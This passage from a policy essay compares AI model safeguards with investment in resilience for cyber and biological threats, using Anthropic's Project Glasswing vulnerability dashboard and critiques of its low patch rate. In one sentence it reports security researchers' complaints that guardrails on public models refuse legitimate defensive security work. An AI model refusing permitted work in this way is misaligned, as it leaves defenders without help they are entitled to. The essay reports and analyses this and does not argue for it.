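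Those older programs mostly find flaws and leave people to work out how to exploit them, whereas GLM-5.3 can build working exploits on its own. Defenders may still gain more than attackers, but the earlier transition is weaker evidence for this than it would be if AI only sped up the search for flaws.

A better argument for resilience is that, like DNA screening, it works whatever tools the attacker used. When open-weight models improve, a chatbot's filters lose value, but a hospital's backups stay just as useful against ransomware. In the earlier example of blocked attackers, displacement rose from 48% to 80% once an open-weight model had caught up with the hosted one, so the share of the filter's benefit that survived fell from 52% to 20%. If a dollar spent on that filter had prevented $5 of harm before, it would now prevent about $1.90, and the next dollar should go to a backup system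 that prevents $2.

Amodei's reply is about biology, where a virus spreads by itself but detection, vaccines and treatment require many people to organise quickly, so much of the damage may be done before any response begins. He supports work on air disinfection, protective equipment and faster vaccines, but expects prevention to remain the main defence for now. This is a good objection to relying on recovery after an attack, but it is less persuasive against the measures Kapoor and Narayanan list for biology, most of which act before one. They want better screening of DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who test these defences by trying to get past them. Amodei also supports mandatory screening, in addition to safeguards on models. The two sides are closer still on cyberattacks, where he thinks defence has a chance of keeping up if people invest in it.

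Whether resilience is neglected is also debatable. Cybersecurity receives $200 billion a year, so resilience can't be short of money overall. The case is stronger for schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and small government agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan name as poorly defended. Surnow, in *Who Pays?*, an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, similarly expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks, because large companies can afford better security. Spending follows the ability to pay, which differs from both the share of harm and the harm a dollar could prevent.

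Even so, extra money for a neglected problem may not do much good. A problem can lack money because money is hard to use well there. Resilience needs legislatures, agencies and thousands of separate organisations to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government is bad at coordinating this. They think this is partly why restrictions on AI companies look attractive, since a president can impose them alone. A developer can install a filter in weeks, while a programme to secure rural hospitals might spend its first year on procurement.

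Safeguards and resilience also affect each other. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders time to fix their software, but safeguards can also get in defenders' way. Surnow writes that only about 50 organisations could use Mythos for the first two months, and that the later expansion to about 200 still favoured large companies. She also reports complaints from security researchers that the guardrails on public models make them nearly useless for their work. The 5% figure leaves out the help that defenders lose because of a filter. Surnow proposes that AI companies, or someone they trust, scan small firms' systems, so that the firms benefit without getting access to the model.

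### What happened to the flaws that Glasswing found

Anthropic, an AI developer, is trying to pay for resilience through Project Glasswing, and the early results show how later steps can limit what the money achieves. A software flaw stops being useful to criminals only after someone has found it, confirmed it, reported it and written a fix, and users have installed the fix. AI made finding flaws much easier. By May, *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that progress depended on how fast people could complete the remaining steps.

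Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. These are the figures for November 2.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by the models, but not necessarily real | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
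| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed only about 17% of what the models found, and maintainers had patched about 12% of what reached them. The stages aren't strictly sequential, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the usual outside review. Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

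Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is much harsher. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. Only 15 of those were added between early September and early November, while the models found 11,813 more possible flaws. Garrity counts entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the dashboard includes every patch Anthropic knows of. The dashboard's total was 421 when he wrote *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) in September, so by that measure maintainers patched 208 more flaws in those two months.

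At that pace, patching the other 4,458 reported flaws would take more than three years, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because some of the reports are wrong and some patches go unannounced. It is unclear how many reports are wrong. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports they published, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Garrity's complaint that the work of sorting real flaws from false alarms is shifting to the maintainers Glasswing promised to help.

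The public figures also leave out a large part of the project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders see only the open-source findings, not the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Organizations seem to fix flaws much faster in their own products. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using a separate Anthropic tool with a weaker model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. The technology for finding flaws was similar for volunteer projects, so the difference in speed probably comes from having paid staff to fix them.

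For open-source software, spending another dollar on finding flaws currently prevents almost no harm. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they need more time to write patches. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, so paying people to write and check patches would probably do far more good, as would sorting the reports better before sending them. Anthropic has begun to support this work through a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers deal with bug reports. Kapoor and Narayanan call efforts like Glasswing "important but insufficient", which seems fair.

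The number of patches is still only a rough measure of the harm prevented. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers have exploited two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the findings matter less than Anthropic suggested. It could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before criminals found them, which was the project's goal. A few flaws usually cause most of the damage, so the 629 patches could prevent much more or much less than 12% of the harm that all the reported flaws would have caused, depending on which flaws they fix.

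Paying maintainers would eventually shift the bottleneck again, from writing patches to installing them. A patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. Surnow reports that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. A large company may be able to update its systems that quickly, but a school with one part-time technician probably can't. Once the patches exist, helping such a school install them may be the best use of the next dollar.
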